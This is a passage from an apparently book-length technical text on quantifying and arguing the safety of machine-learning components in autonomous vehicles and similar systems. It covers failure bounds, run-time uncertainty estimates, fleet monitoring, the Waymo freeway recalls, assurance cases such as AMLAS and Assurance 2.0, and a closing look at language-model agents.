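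Rare disasters are harder to deal with because a favourable record may be too short to contain one. Suppose a software fault causes a crash once per 500 million miles and kills ten people each time. It adds two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly double the death rate for human drivers of 1.09. Yet a fleet has about a 90 percent chance of driving 50 million miles without such a crash. Adkins argues that regulators should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by a single incident or viral video, and he is right about ordinary crashes. But one incident may be the only warning of a fault that could kill many people at once, so engineers have to find out whether its cause exists in the rest of the fleet.

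## Updating the failure estimate in operation

A failure rate measured before service is an average over the test conditions, and it goes out of date as the operating environment changes. Once a system is running, engineers can use the current conditions to estimate how likely its latest output is to be wrong. They can also revise the average as operating data from the fleet accumulates.

### Estimating the error of a single output

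An uncertainty wrapper is software around a trained model that attaches an estimated error probability to each output. It relies on measurements of conditions such as brightness, rain and dirt on the lens. Before deployment, developers group their test cases by these measurements, usually with a decision tree, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate in each group. In operation, the wrapper finds the current image's group and reports that group's limit.

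Suppose the site vehicle's detector missed 10 people in 10,000 daylight test encounters and 100 people in 1,100 after dark. At 95 percent confidence, its chance of missing a person is at most 0.17 percent by day and about 11 percent at night. The vehicle could drive normally in daylight and switch to a fallback when the light fades. However, each figure is an average over all encounters in that light. The wrapper still assigns the daylight figure to a worker crouching in dark clothing at noon, because it measures only the light.

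Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to include run-time checks of this kind in the overall failure probability. They combine the model's error rate in tests with mistakes in the test labels and with use outside the intended scope:

P(failure without a warning) ≤ (e + w) × (1 − s − d) + s × (1 − g)

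- e is the upper confidence limit on the error rate in tests.
- w is the share of test labels that are wrong.
- s is the share of use that falls outside the intended scope.
- d is the share of the model's errors that a run-time check, such as a wrapper, detects.
- g is the share of out-of-scope use that a separate check detects.

The formula assumes that the model is always wrong outside its scope, because nobody can test a representative sample of out-of-scope cases. It has no separate term for image quality during operation. Rain on the lens raises the average error rate e, and a wrapper that detects the rain raises d.

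Kläs and colleagues use the example of a network that looks for stop signs on public roads in Germany. They require 99.99 percent confidence that it overlooks a sign without warning the car in at most 2 cases in 1,000. With tests alone, the network would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. The table shows how the limit on e changes as they add the other terms one at a time.

| Added to the calculation | Highest permitted value of e |
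|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use is outside the scope | 0.0015 |
| A run-time check detects at least 30% of the missed signs | 0.0021 |
| A position check detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 |
| One test label in 1,000 is wrong | 0.0015 |

The run-time check caught 85 of about 200 missed signs, or 43 percent, but a sample this small supports a catch rate of only 30 percent at the required confidence. Driving outside Germany accounts for half of the out-of-scope use, and the position check detects it by satellite navigation. Wrong labels on the test images then cancel the whole benefit of both checks, so a developer might gain as much from relabelling those images as from building the checks.

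The share of out-of-scope use, s, grows as road authorities redesign signs and new kinds of vehicle appear. Kläs and colleagues estimate s from fleet data and expert judgment. If e were 0.0020 and the labels were perfect, the argument with both checks would hold until s reached about 0.12 percent. The operator has to keep measuring s to know when a safety case built this way stops being valid.

### Unfamiliar inputs and conformal prediction

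More general detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare each image with the training or test data and raise an alarm if it looks too different. Developers can set the threshold so that, for example, 1 percent of familiar images trigger an alarm. This false-alarm rate holds as long as the mix of familiar images stays the same, but it does not measure how many unfamiliar images the detector catches. Measuring that would require a representative sample of everything unfamiliar, which Kläs and colleagues point out does not exist. They recommend these detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to give them credit in the calculation. The position check is different because developers can estimate how often cars cross the border.

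With conformal prediction, the model outputs a set of possible labels instead of one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. Developers take labelled examples that they did not use in training and score how badly the model's output fits the right label in each. They set a threshold so that slightly more than 99 percent of these scores are at or below it, which allows for the finite sample. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee needs no assumption about the model, but the new image and the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely.

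For the site vehicle, the labels could be "person" and "clear", and the vehicle would stop whenever the set of predicted labels includes "person". To guarantee a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the operator needs at least 9,999 example encounters with people. With that minimum, the threshold is the worst score among them. The guarantee is an average over the example sets the operator might have collected. For any particular example set, the true miss rate has a 37 percent chance of exceeding 10⁻⁴. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30,000 examples, the same number as the zero-failure bound. The vehicle may also stop constantly, because a threshold loose enough to detect the person in the hardest of 9,999 examples will also cause many shadows to be labeled "person".

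The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change, for instance when the vehicle moves to another site or the workers get new jackets. Retraining the model also invalidates the old scores. Even if nothing changes, the guarantee holds only on average, so the set may omit the right label far more often on rainy evenings. Developers can calibrate separately for rainy evenings, but they then need enough examples from them.

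### CUBICS

A wrapper's limits come from tests before service. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps revising such estimates with data from operation. The component can run in shadow mode, in which its outputs have no effect on the vehicle, or behind a safeguard. The method has five steps:

1. Engineers choose the conditions that affect the component, such as rain, wind and time of day. Every combination is a situation, so three conditions with two values each give eight situations.
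2. The software estimates how probable each situation is at the moment, and records whether the component succeeded or failed.
3. It divides each result among the situations in proportion to their probabilities. If there is an 80 percent chance of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.
4. For a situation with r successes and f failures, it calculates a belief of r/(r + f + 2) that the component works and an uncertainty of 2/(r + f + 2). The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, unless engineers have reason to choose another starting point.
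5. It weights the situations by how often they occur and combines them into one overall estimate.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates in eight situations, and the estimates converged on those rates. They then applied the method to the object detector YOLOv12, using BDD100K, a collection of American street images. The table shows some of the results for detecting people.

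| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

A reviewer can't see the poor result in fog from the pooled figure. CUBICS' overall estimate is also 65.3 percent, with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled estimate. But that uncertainty is only 0.0017, so a reviewer has to look at the results for each situation to notice the problem.

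In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people, which is not adequate, yet Herd and colleagues treat this as a situation in which performance seems adequate but needs more testing. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 8 to 45 percent, well below the result in clear weather, although the 22 people may have come from only a few images. The data included only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. For that case, CUBICS estimates a success rate of 33 percent with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is a sensible way to express that almost nothing is known.

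The rule for dividing results is less convincing. Suppose a sensor on the site vehicle gives an 80 percent chance that it is day, and the detector misses someone. CUBICS assigns 80 percent of that miss to daylight. But the detector misses one person in 1,000 by day and one in 11 after dark, so the miss is strong evidence that it was dark, and Bayes' theorem puts the probability of darkness at 96 percent. CUBICS therefore makes difficult situations look safer than they are whenever the conditions are uncertain. The evaluation didn't test this, because the simulation supplied the true situation and the images came with labels for weather and time of day. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog rose noticeably.

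The paper also acknowledges that the method counts missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as missing a close one, never discounts old data, and cannot estimate performance in a situation that nobody has defined. But defining situations by ten conditions with three values each would produce 59,049 of them, most with hardly any data.

### Growing the fleet in stages

Affordable testing cannot support a claim about an aircraft type's whole service life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with the 100 million to 1 billion flights that a type may make. It argues that certification initially needs to provide enough confidence for only about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If no failure occurs in that time, the record supports a claim about the next six months, when the fleet is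 larger.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this "confidence bootstrapping" and have developed it for autonomous vehicles. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they consider the practice inevitable because claims of very high safety always have a non-negligible chance of being wrong. Salako and Muhammad write that the method uses CBI to calculate a lower limit on the probability that the fleet will complete a stated future period without a failure.

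The site vehicle can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the operator is 90 percent confident that the detector meets its goal of 10⁻⁵ misses per encounter, and the detector has passed n encounters without a miss. The probability that it passes the next m as well is at least the lowest value, over all miss rates q above the goal, of

[0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ⁺ᵐ + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ].

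The least favourable value of q describes a detector good enough to have passed so far but bad enough to fail soon. If all ten vehicles were released for a year after 200 staged encounters without a miss, they would have about 200 encounters with people, and the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 2.8 percent. With only one vehicle and 20 encounters, that chance would be at most 0.4 percent.

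Staging limits how many people a bad detector can endanger before anyone discovers it, but it doesn't make the detector better. A small fleet gathers evidence slowly. After a clean year with one vehicle, the operator has 220 clean encounters instead of 200, which hardly justifies a large expansion. The operator might therefore continue staged tests alongside normal work. The calculation also assumes that the next stage resembles the last. Adding vehicles on the same site fits that assumption much better than adding night shifts.

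### Safety performance indicators

Operators need to know early if an assumption in the safety case stops being true. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the case, with a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. Developers who follow UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, are expected to define such indicators.

Collisions are a poor indicator for the site vehicle because they should be so rare. Even if the fleet hit people ten times as often as permitted, the operator would wait five years on average for the first collision. Events that come earlier in the chain are more useful:

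| Claim in the safety case | What the operator counts | Expected per year in a fleet of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one person in 100 | Stops by the laser scanner for a person the detector did not report | 2 |
| Each vehicle meets a person once per 100 hours | All encounters with people | 200 |
| Each vehicle stops needlessly once per 10 hours | Stops with nobody in the path | 2,000 |

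Suppose the operator withdraws the fleet after six stops of the first kind within a year. If the detector is as good as claimed, the chance of a withdrawal in any year is about 1.7 percent. If the detector has become five times worse, the chance is 93 percent. The indicator omits people whom both the detector and the scanner miss, so the operator needs another source of data on these cases, such as workers' reports of near misses.

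Frequent checks create more opportunities for a false alarm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses a few true labels and many machine-generated ones to calculate a lower limit on the risk so far. The limit stays valid however often the operator checks it, and an alarm means that the risk has almost certainly become too high.

If the operator waits until the evidence disproves a claim before withdrawing the fleet, the vehicles will have been running without a valid safety argument since the evidence stopped supporting that claim. A more suitable trigger for withdrawal is the point when the operator can no longer show that the risk is within the limit. Some claims can be disproved without statistics. If the safety case includes the claim that no fault in the planner can block the brakes, one case of a planner fault blocking them is enough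 to withdraw every vehicle.

Zhao and colleagues consider a developer who attributes a first fatality to bad luck and asks to continue driving until the record supports the original claim again. The car in the earlier example would have to drive more than a billion further miles. In practice, the developer has to find the cause and change something, and the new version then has no record of its own.

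### Moving to a new city or a new version

Discarding the old record entirely would waste relevant evidence. Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to a car that has driven A miles without a fatality in one city and B miles in another. As before, the assessor is 90 percent confident (θ = 0.9) that the car meets its goal ε in the first city, and wants 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate in the second is below the human rate p. The new belief is a confidence φ that the second city is no worse than the first. In the worst case, there are three possibilities:

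- The car just meets its goal in both cities. This has probability φ + θ − 1.
- Its rate just exceeds the human rate in both cities. This has probability 1 − θ.
- It is nearly perfect in the first city, with the lowest rate physically possible, but just exceeds the human rate in the second. This has probability 1 − φ.

Multiplying each probability by the chance of a clean record gives the weights

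good = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᴬ⁺ᴮ
bad in both = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᴬ⁺ᴮ
bad only in the second = (1 − φ)(1 − p_l)ᴬ(1 − p)ᴮ,

where p_l is that lowest possible rate. The confidence in the second city is the first weight divided by the sum of all three.

Driving in the first city reduces the second weight but barely affects the third, because a nearly perfect car would have a clean record there anyway. Only miles in the second city can reduce the third weight. The table shows the effect after 69 million miles in the first city, just enough to support the claim there.

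| φ | Confidence before driving in the second city | Miles still needed there | Miles needed there without the first city's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None | 69 million |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 80% | 74% | 177 million | 194 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the bottom figure as about 170 million, which they read from a graph. Despite its good record, the car needs far more miles in the second city than the 69 million it took to show that it meets the goal in the first, because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence in the goal for the first city but has no such direct belief about the second. With φ at 80 percent, the assessor's beliefs guarantee only 70 percent confidence that the car meets the goal in the second city. The 69 million miles in the first city still help, but they replace only 17 million in the second when φ is 80 percent, compared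 with 60 million when φ is 99 percent.

An extremely long clean record in the first city can even weaken the safety case for the second. With φ at 99 percent, more driving in the first city soon removes the need for any in the second. But after about 14 billion clean miles, the record fits a nearly perfect car much better than one that only just meets its goal, and the remaining 1 percent of doubt becomes important again. As with correlated tests, this effect comes from assuming the worst case.

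The same calculation applies to a software update, with versions in place of cities. The difficulty is justifying φ. An assessor might defend 99 percent for a move to a city with less rain and similar streets, but that figure would be hard to defend for a retrained network, because the network may make new errors on any input.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds the missing belief about the new surroundings. The assessor is equally confident that the car meets its goal before and after the change. In the paper's example, a car drives in a city through autumn and winter, then continues through spring and summer. For each period, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 percent confident that spring and summer are no worse than autumn and winter,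 based on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14 to 9 percent.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000 is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Both confidence figures are higher than the stated beliefs support. The least favourable combination that satisfies all of those beliefs gives about 83 percent without the winter evidence and 85 percent with it, although the winter scenarios then replace about 160 summer ones. In both calculations, the older winter evidence is worth much less per scenario than new summer evidence, and its value levels off because no winter record can rule out that the car performs worse in summer.

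The 90 percent figure is also weakly supported. Having fewer rainy or dark scenarios makes summer safer only if the car handles each type of scenario as well in summer as in other seasons, and if there are no new types in summer, such as street festivals. The method covers only software that doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

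In spring 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on American freeways. The Washington Times (2026) lists one case in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software does not recognise that a road is closed, it cannot detect that the car has left its intended scope, so a fallback that depends on this recognition does not start.

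Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and, from 16 June, installed software meant to keep them out of freeway construction zones and to detect when they were in one (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that freeway service resumed in the summer and that cars then entered closed lanes again. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the company stopped freeway trips throughout the United States and filed another recall, for which it was still developing a remedy on 20 November.

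The assumption that the new version had fixed the problem proved wrong. A summer without cases could have provided little support for it. The 13 spring cases fell on only three days in a 38-day period, so they were clearly not independent, and counting days makes more sense than counting cars. At that rate, it would have taken about 380 days without a case to show with 95 percent confidence that the update had made such days ten times rarer. The decision to resume therefore had to rest mainly on engineering analysis and tests of the update.

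Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane cases behind the November recall, so its crash rate would not have revealed the problem. A better indicator would be the number of times its cars entered a closed lane, counted by comparing their routes with road authorities' closure notices. If the five cars on 19 April drove into the same closure, an alarm after the first entry could have kept the other four out.

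## Doubt about the safety argument itself

After 30,000 encounters without a miss, the site operator can claim with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses at most one person in 10,000. The failure probability describes the detector, while the confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports the claim. The confidence would fall if someone discovered that many of the test labels were wrong, even though the detector had not changed.

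The 95 percent figure accounts only for the possibility that chance made the test results misleading. The operator may also have misjudged which encounters occur on the site, overlooked a hazard or made a mistake in the reasoning that links the tests to the claim. An assessor who considers all of this has to judge how likely the claim is to be true. That probability, called "confidence" from here on, may be well below 95 percent.

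### How doubt raises the failure probability

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculate what such doubt does to the failure probability. Suppose an assessor sees a probability x that the claim is false, so that the component fails more often than the claimed rate y. If the claim is true, the component fails on the next demand with a probability of at most y. If it is false, nothing in the assessor's stated belief limits how bad the component is, and in the worst case it fails every time. Together, these possibilities give

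P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If x is 0.05 and y is 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 0.05. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that the detector misses at most one person in 10,000 therefore cannot, on that belief alone, rule out a one in 20 chance that it misses the next person. Nearly all of the bound comes from the 5 percent doubt, so a stricter claim of 10⁻⁶, held with the same confidence, would leave it at about 0.05.

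An assessor who claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ needs 99.91 percent confidence in that claim to show an overall failure probability of 10⁻³. The site vehicle's limit is 10⁻⁴, so a claim of 10⁻⁵ would need 99.991 percent confidence. For a limit of 10⁻⁵, the required confidence exceeds 99.999 percent. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright doubt that any real expert would express that much confidence, or that others would believe an expert who did.

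The worst case is extreme, because a few hours of testing would reveal a detector that missed everyone. The table shows how further evidence changes the bound for an assessor who starts with 95 percent confidence in 10⁻⁴. The clean encounters must not have contributed to the original 95 percent.

| Further evidence | Bound on the probability of missing the next person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| 100 clean encounters | 0.0003 |
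| 1,000 clean encounters | 0.00012 |
| Proof that the claim is wrong by a factor of 100 at most | 0.0006 |
| A second, independent argument that also gives 95% confidence | 0.0026 |
| A 50% chance that the detector is perfect | 0.05 |

Even a short test makes a large difference because a very bad detector would almost certainly fail it. After 100 encounters without a miss, the least favourable alternative is a detector that misses about one person in 100. This is CBI applied to the average failure probability, and here too the bound cannot fall below 10⁻⁴, the rate the assessor believes in. The new tests must also be able to expose the problem the assessor is worried about. If the assessor doubts that test workers behave like real ones, 100 more encounters with the same test workers will not reduce that doubt.

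The other kinds of evidence have limitations too. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright think it is harder to defend a cap on how wrong the claim could be. A second argument helps much less if it shares an assumption with the first, because a 1 percent chance that the assumption is false keeps the bound above 0.01. Belief in perfection hardly changes the result because it reduces only the contribution of y, which was already tiny. Such a belief would help if the assessor were 99.9 percent sure that the component was perfect, but nobody could defend that level of confidence about a neural network.

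Doubt can also substantially weaken a reliability claim under less extreme assumptions. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright describe an assessor whose best guess for a safety function is 0.003 failures per demand, in the middle of the SIL 2 band. They represent the assessor's uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high failure rates. If the assessor is less than about 67 percent confident that the function meets SIL 2, this tail raises the average failure probability into the SIL 1 band. The result supports assessors' habit of accepting evidence for one level as support for the level below. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about the development of the protection software weakened its reliability claim by a factor of ten.

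An earlier study of computers in the British nuclear industry recommended a companion to ALARP, called ACARP, under which confidence in a claim should be as high as reasonably practicable. This would justify spending money on tests and analyses that leave the system unchanged. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, a follow-up to the 2007 paper, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgment to remain part of safety cases because much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

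### Locating the doubt

The bound shows how much a doubt could matter but not where it comes from. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for assurance deficits, the gaps in knowledge that weaken an argument. Following a method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2011, they examine the context of each claim, the evidence for it and the inference from one to the other. Their example is a pedestrian detector with an added check that rejects unfamiliar inputs, and this check has a deficit in all three places:

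- **Context:** The developers assume that they can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This requires a complete description of what pedestrians and streets look like, which they don't have.
- **Evidence:** Tests of the check may not show how well it works in service, because unfamiliar inputs are rare and the testers had to invent or alter some of them.
- **Inference:** Even a check that works perfectly may barely reduce the failure rate, if most failures happen on familiar inputs.

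Burton and Herd also grade uncertainty on four levels, taken from the economist Sheila Dow. For the site vehicle's 30,000 clean encounters, the first level is the natural variation between encounters, and the second is the statistical confidence the test gives. The third is whether the test data are complete and valid, and the fourth is whether anyone understands the site and the detector well enough to know what a valid test would be. Statistics can measure the first two levels, but the third and fourth depend increasingly on judgment, so a very precise test result can rest on assumptions that nobody has checked.

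The gap between the estimated and real failure rates is particularly sensitive to the two upper levels, partly because developers never fully know the operational profile. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) also makes this point.

Some deficits disappear if developers simplify the task. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the detector to report every obstacle, human or not, so that developers don't have to define a pedestrian. On the building site, the vehicle would then stop for every loose tarpaulin and bag of cement, and it already makes more needless stops than its limit allows. Burton and Herd also suggest restricting the conditions of use and collecting more observations in service.

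The three categories overlap. Burton and Herd classify the incomplete understanding of what a pedestrian is as a problem with the evidence, while Burton classifies it as a problem with the context in the 2023 slides *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*. The overlap matters little as long as somebody records the doubt. A more serious limitation is that the method finds deficits without measuring their effect on the failure rate, so a reviewer with a list of 20 deficits may not know which to address first.

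### AMLAS and its six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a process from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. Each stage produces documents and test results, and a template shows how to arrange them into an argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

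1. **Scoping.** The team derives the component's safety requirements from those of the whole car. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the images taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of images. That last figure would still allow hundreds of false reports an hour, so safety depends on how the car combines successive images. The template simply assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole car have identified the right requirements.
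2. **Machine-learning requirements.** The team translates these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the detector must maintain in rain, fog and glare and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Like the underwater vehicle's score, this one mixes several kinds of error, so reaching it does not guarantee that the detector meets each original requirement.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads. It also adds synthetic images because there are too few with heavy rain. The listed conditions allow up to 1,728 combinations. To check the 95 percent requirement separately in each, with 95 percent confidence, the team would need at least 59 images per combination without a miss, or about 102,000 in total.
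4. **Model learning.** The team trains many candidate networks, records the reasons for its choices and selects the network with the best balance between missed and false signs. The winner probably owes part of its score to luck on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen network on new data, with extra difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These cases help to find weaknesses but bias the measured error rate. A verification tool can also prove that fog below a certain density does not change the network's answer for the images in the test. The proof relies on a mathematical model of fog, which may not resemble real fog closely enough.
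6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network in the car, repeats the tests on the car's own computer and monitors whether its assumptions continue to hold. In the example, the network has to run on simpler software that stores its weights less precisely, which could make it less accurate.

Stage 2 contains a faulty inference. The score measures position by how far the predicted box overlaps the true one in the image, while the safety requirement is in metres on the road. To connect them, Paterson and colleagues propose showing that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case depends on the converse: any box that breaks the limit must have too little overlap. Otherwise, the detector could put a sign in a dangerously wrong position and still be scored as having found it.

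Doubt about an early stage of a safety argument may emerge only in the last stage. When a team applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, a new hazard appeared during deployment. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit the hazard analysis from the first stage.

Paterson and colleagues recommend separate arguments for confidence in the context but leave them out of the templates to keep the diagrams readable. A team that only fills in the templates could therefore produce a case that looks complete but doesn't address the main doubts about it. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that advises on sepsis treatment, an emergency brake and a wildfire alarm. These applications show that engineers can follow the process, but they don't establish that the resulting safety cases are more often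 right. Paterson and colleagues list choosing precise metrics, justifying data requirements and monitoring in service as open problems.

### Meeting the target and doing everything practicable

AMLAS combines test results with evidence of good development practice, but Kläs and colleagues separate the two at the top of the safety case. One argument is that the component meets a numerical target with a stated level of confidence, and the other is that the developers avoided and removed faults as far as was reasonably practicable.

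The first line draws on the specification, the final tests and the checks in operation. The second also covers how developers built and analysed the model, including how they chose its design and investigated its errors. This work can lower the failure rate but does not measure it.

Kläs and colleagues explain the need for the second line using the example of a warning system for a very small risk. The risk is acceptable even without a warning, so a system that often fails to warn is better than none, and its numerical target can be lenient. A careless team could easily meet such a target, so the second line requires the team to make the further improvements that are worth their cost.

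The second line cannot compensate for a missed target. Suppose the site vehicle's detector still misses one person in 100 after the operator has tried every affordable improvement. The miss rate may be as low as reasonably practicable, but it is still 100 times the limit. The operator has to add a safeguard, restrict the vehicle's use or keep it out of use.

The answer is less clear when the test results meet the target but an assessor doubts the tests. Suppose the assessor sees a 5 percent chance that the staged encounters are unrepresentative and the true miss rate is higher than claimed. Detailed records of how the operator sampled real encounters might reduce this chance to 2 percent. The worst-case bound on the failure probability would then fall from 0.05 to 0.02, which is still 200 times the limit. Good practice can therefore strengthen the numerical argument if it addresses a specific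 doubt about the evidence. A long search for the best network design would not help, because it doesn't affect whether the encounters were representative. The assessor must also avoid counting the same records twice, once when setting the original confidence and again as a reason to raise it.

A weakness of the second line is that nobody has established which set of measures is enough for machine learning. A team could stop when further measures bring too little improvement for their cost, but improvement may also level off because the team has run out of ideas.

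### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or the argument for it may fail. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* to assess whether a safety case deserves confidence. They examine whether the case's logic is sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives a deliberate search for objections, and what risks remain. Their goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the assessor has searched thoroughly enough to expect that no new information will overturn the conclusion.

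The site vehicle's stopping device can illustrate the search for objections. The operator claims the device detects at least 99 of every 100 people the detector misses. The evidence is 299 staged encounters in which the detector missed the person and the device stopped the vehicle every time.

A reviewer proposes a defeater. All the tests took place in dry weather, and wet black rainwear may reflect too little laser light for the device's scanner to detect. The detector already performs poorly on dark clothing, so it and the device could both miss the same worker. If wet black rainwear accounted for 10 percent of the detector's misses and the device failed in all of those cases, the vehicle would hit people at least ten times as often as its limit allows.

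To answer the defeater, the operator first measures how much of the scanner's light the workers' clothing reflects. The scanner can detect a surface 5 metres away, which is farther than the vehicle's stopping distance on wet ground, if the surface reflects at least 2 percent of that light. The darkest jacket on the site reflects 6 percent when soaked. The operator then stages another 299 encounters in the rain with a test worker in that jacket, and the device detects the worker every time. These invented results would refute the defeater for the clothing now in use.

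The answer to a defeater can have defeaters of its own. Dirt on the scanner's window could absorb enough light to make the measurements irrelevant, so the operator also has to show that the scanner monitors its window and stops the vehicle when the window gets too dirty. No test today can rule out darker jackets next year, but the operator can make a clothing rule part of the safety case's context and record the chance that someone breaks it as a residual risk.

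Some defeaters turn out to be true. If the scanner's beam passes over people who are crouching, the operator has to change the device or withdraw the claim. If the team has refuted every recorded defeater, the system may be excellent, or nobody may have looked for difficult objections. Burton and Herd's three categories can help reviewers find more of these objections, but reviewers who share the designers' assumptions may still overlook the same problems. At least some reviewers should therefore come from outside the team.

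### Should confidence be a number?

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed methods that assign a confidence value to each part of a safety argument and combine the values into an overall score. They found little evidence that the scores were trustworthy. Supporters usually presented one example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also produce implausible results.

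Suppose the site vehicle's safety case covers 20 hazards, and the assessor is 99 percent confident that the operator has controlled 19 of them but has no confidence about the last. Averaging these values gives a score of 94 percent to a vehicle with an uncontrolled hazard. Counting refuted defeaters can also mislead. A team that has refuted seven out of ten defeaters can raise its score from 70 to 85 percent by adding ten trivial ones and refuting them all.

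Burton and Herd add that any overall score depends on reliable values for the individual parts, and that these values are uncertain and subjective.

One reply is to combine the values by a rule that lets a weak subclaim limit overall confidence. If the top claim requires every subclaim to be true, confidence in it can be no higher than confidence in the weakest subclaim, and no lower than 100 percent minus the sum of the doubts about all the subclaims. These limits, known as Fréchet bounds, hold however the doubts are related. In the example with the uncontrolled hazard, they correctly give zero confidence. If the assessor were 99 percent confident about each of the 20 hazards, overall confidence would lie between 80 and 99 percent. With 100 such hazards, it could be anywhere from zero to 99 percent, so the method gives little information about a large safety case.

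Assurance 2.0 gives such calculations a limited role. Assessors still judge an argument mainly by checking that its logic is sound and searching for defeaters, and they use the numbers to compare the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would add. This is a reasonable response to the lack of validation, because assessors can use a rough figure to find which part of an argument needs work without relying on it to decide whether the system is safe.

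Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright defend numbers on more basic grounds, arguing that doubt affects the risk whether or not anyone quantifies it. They also asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of a safety function. The experts received further information on request and later discussed the case. Three doubted the system so strongly that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it met SIL 2 or better, yet the average failure probability from their judgments was about 0.01, on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

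The experiment did not test whether the experts were right, so it does not provide the validation Graydon and Holloway demand. They also suspect that the result depends on who supplies the numbers, and the split between the experts supports this. But the experts' numbers showed that the confident majority's own beliefs put the system at the very edge of the level they thought it met. Nobody could have seen this if all 12 had only called the evidence "adequate" or "inadequate".

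## Components built on general-purpose AI models

The site vehicle's detector has one task and a short list of possible outputs. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can attempt almost any task described in words. An agent is a program that lets such a model act, for instance by changing records or running other software, and feeds the result of each action back to the model.

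Suppose the site operator adds an agent that reads messages from the foremen and marks areas on the vehicle's map as open or closed. A foreman writes that a trench "will be filled by Friday", and the agent opens the area on Thursday. Workers in the trench are below the view of both the detector and the stopping device, so neither would keep the vehicle out.

Unlike with light and weather, the operator can't list the conditions that make a message difficult. The operational profile also depends on the agent's own performance, because foremen who find that the agent handles short notes will start sending longer and vaguer ones. The same message may also lead to a correct change one day and a wrong one the next. Pai's formula for the failure probability counts each input as either 0 or 1. For an agent, that number becomes a probability, and estimating it requires repeated runs on the same input.

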